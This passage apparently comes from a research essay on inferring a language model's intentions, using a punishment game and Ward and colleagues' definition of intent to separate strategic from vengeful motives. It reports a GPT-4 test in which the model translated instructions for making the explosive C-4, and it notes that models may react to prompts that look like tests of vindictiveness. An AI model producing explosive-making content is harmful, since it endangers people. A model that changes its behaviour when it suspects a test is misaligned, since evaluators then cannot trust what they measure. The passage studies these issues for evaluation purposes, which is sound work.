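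On this definition, agents also intend the steps they need to reach a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans. Likewise, if a strategic player's threat works only by making a cheat lose points, the player intends that loss as a means. Evidence that a model intended to harm someone therefore doesn't show that it wanted revenge. The experimenter has to find out whether the harm still matters to the model once the benefits of causing it are secure.

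Suppose the model and the cheat will meet once more, and open punishment raises the cheat's chance of giving by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 points to the model. A purely strategic model spends 6 points on punishment to gain those 10. If the experimenter guarantees the same improvement in the cheat's behaviour whether or not the model punishes, the strategic model keeps its 6 points. A model that cares only about revenge, and values the cheat's 30-point loss at 7.5 points (a θ of 0.25), still punishes.

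The experimenter could instead guarantee the loss. A fee would take exactly 30 points from the cheat whatever the model did. Only if the model spent its 6 points would the cheat believe the model was responsible and behave better as a result. The vengeful model would now keep its points, and the strategic one would still spend them. Together, the two guarantees can also identify models with mixed motives.

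| Why the model punishes | Better behaviour guaranteed | Loss guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy only | stops | still pays |
| Revenge only | still pays | stops |
| Both, and either would be enough alone | still pays | still pays |
| Both, and neither would be enough alone | stops | stops |

In the third row, the model values better behaviour at 10 points and the loss at 7.5. If the experimenter guarantees only one, the other is still worth giving up 6 points for, so the model stops punishing only when both are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues allow for such cases by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action as good.

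The hidden, final game would miss the weak revenge-like motive of the model in the last row. This model values better behaviour at 4 points and the loss at 3, so it gives up 6 points to punish in an open game, where punishing is worth 7 to it, but never in a hidden one, where punishing is worth only 3. Guaranteeing the loss whether or not the model punishes would reveal the motive, because punishing in the open game would then be worth only 4 points and the model would stop.

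This definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which an experimenter cannot see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version based on behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best action whichever outcome is fixed and departs from its usual choice only when it has a reason to. These are strong assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must supply. Ward and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

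Their own tests with GPT-4 show how the method can succeed and fail. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence made it recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

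Telling a model that punishment is useless could reduce punishment simply by making the prompt look like a test of whether the model is vindictive. The experimenter should also run a version with an equally prominent sentence saying that punishment *will* improve the partner's behaviour. If punishment falls by the same amount in both versions, the model is reacting to the mention of whether punishment works, and the fall doesn't show whether its punishments were strategic.
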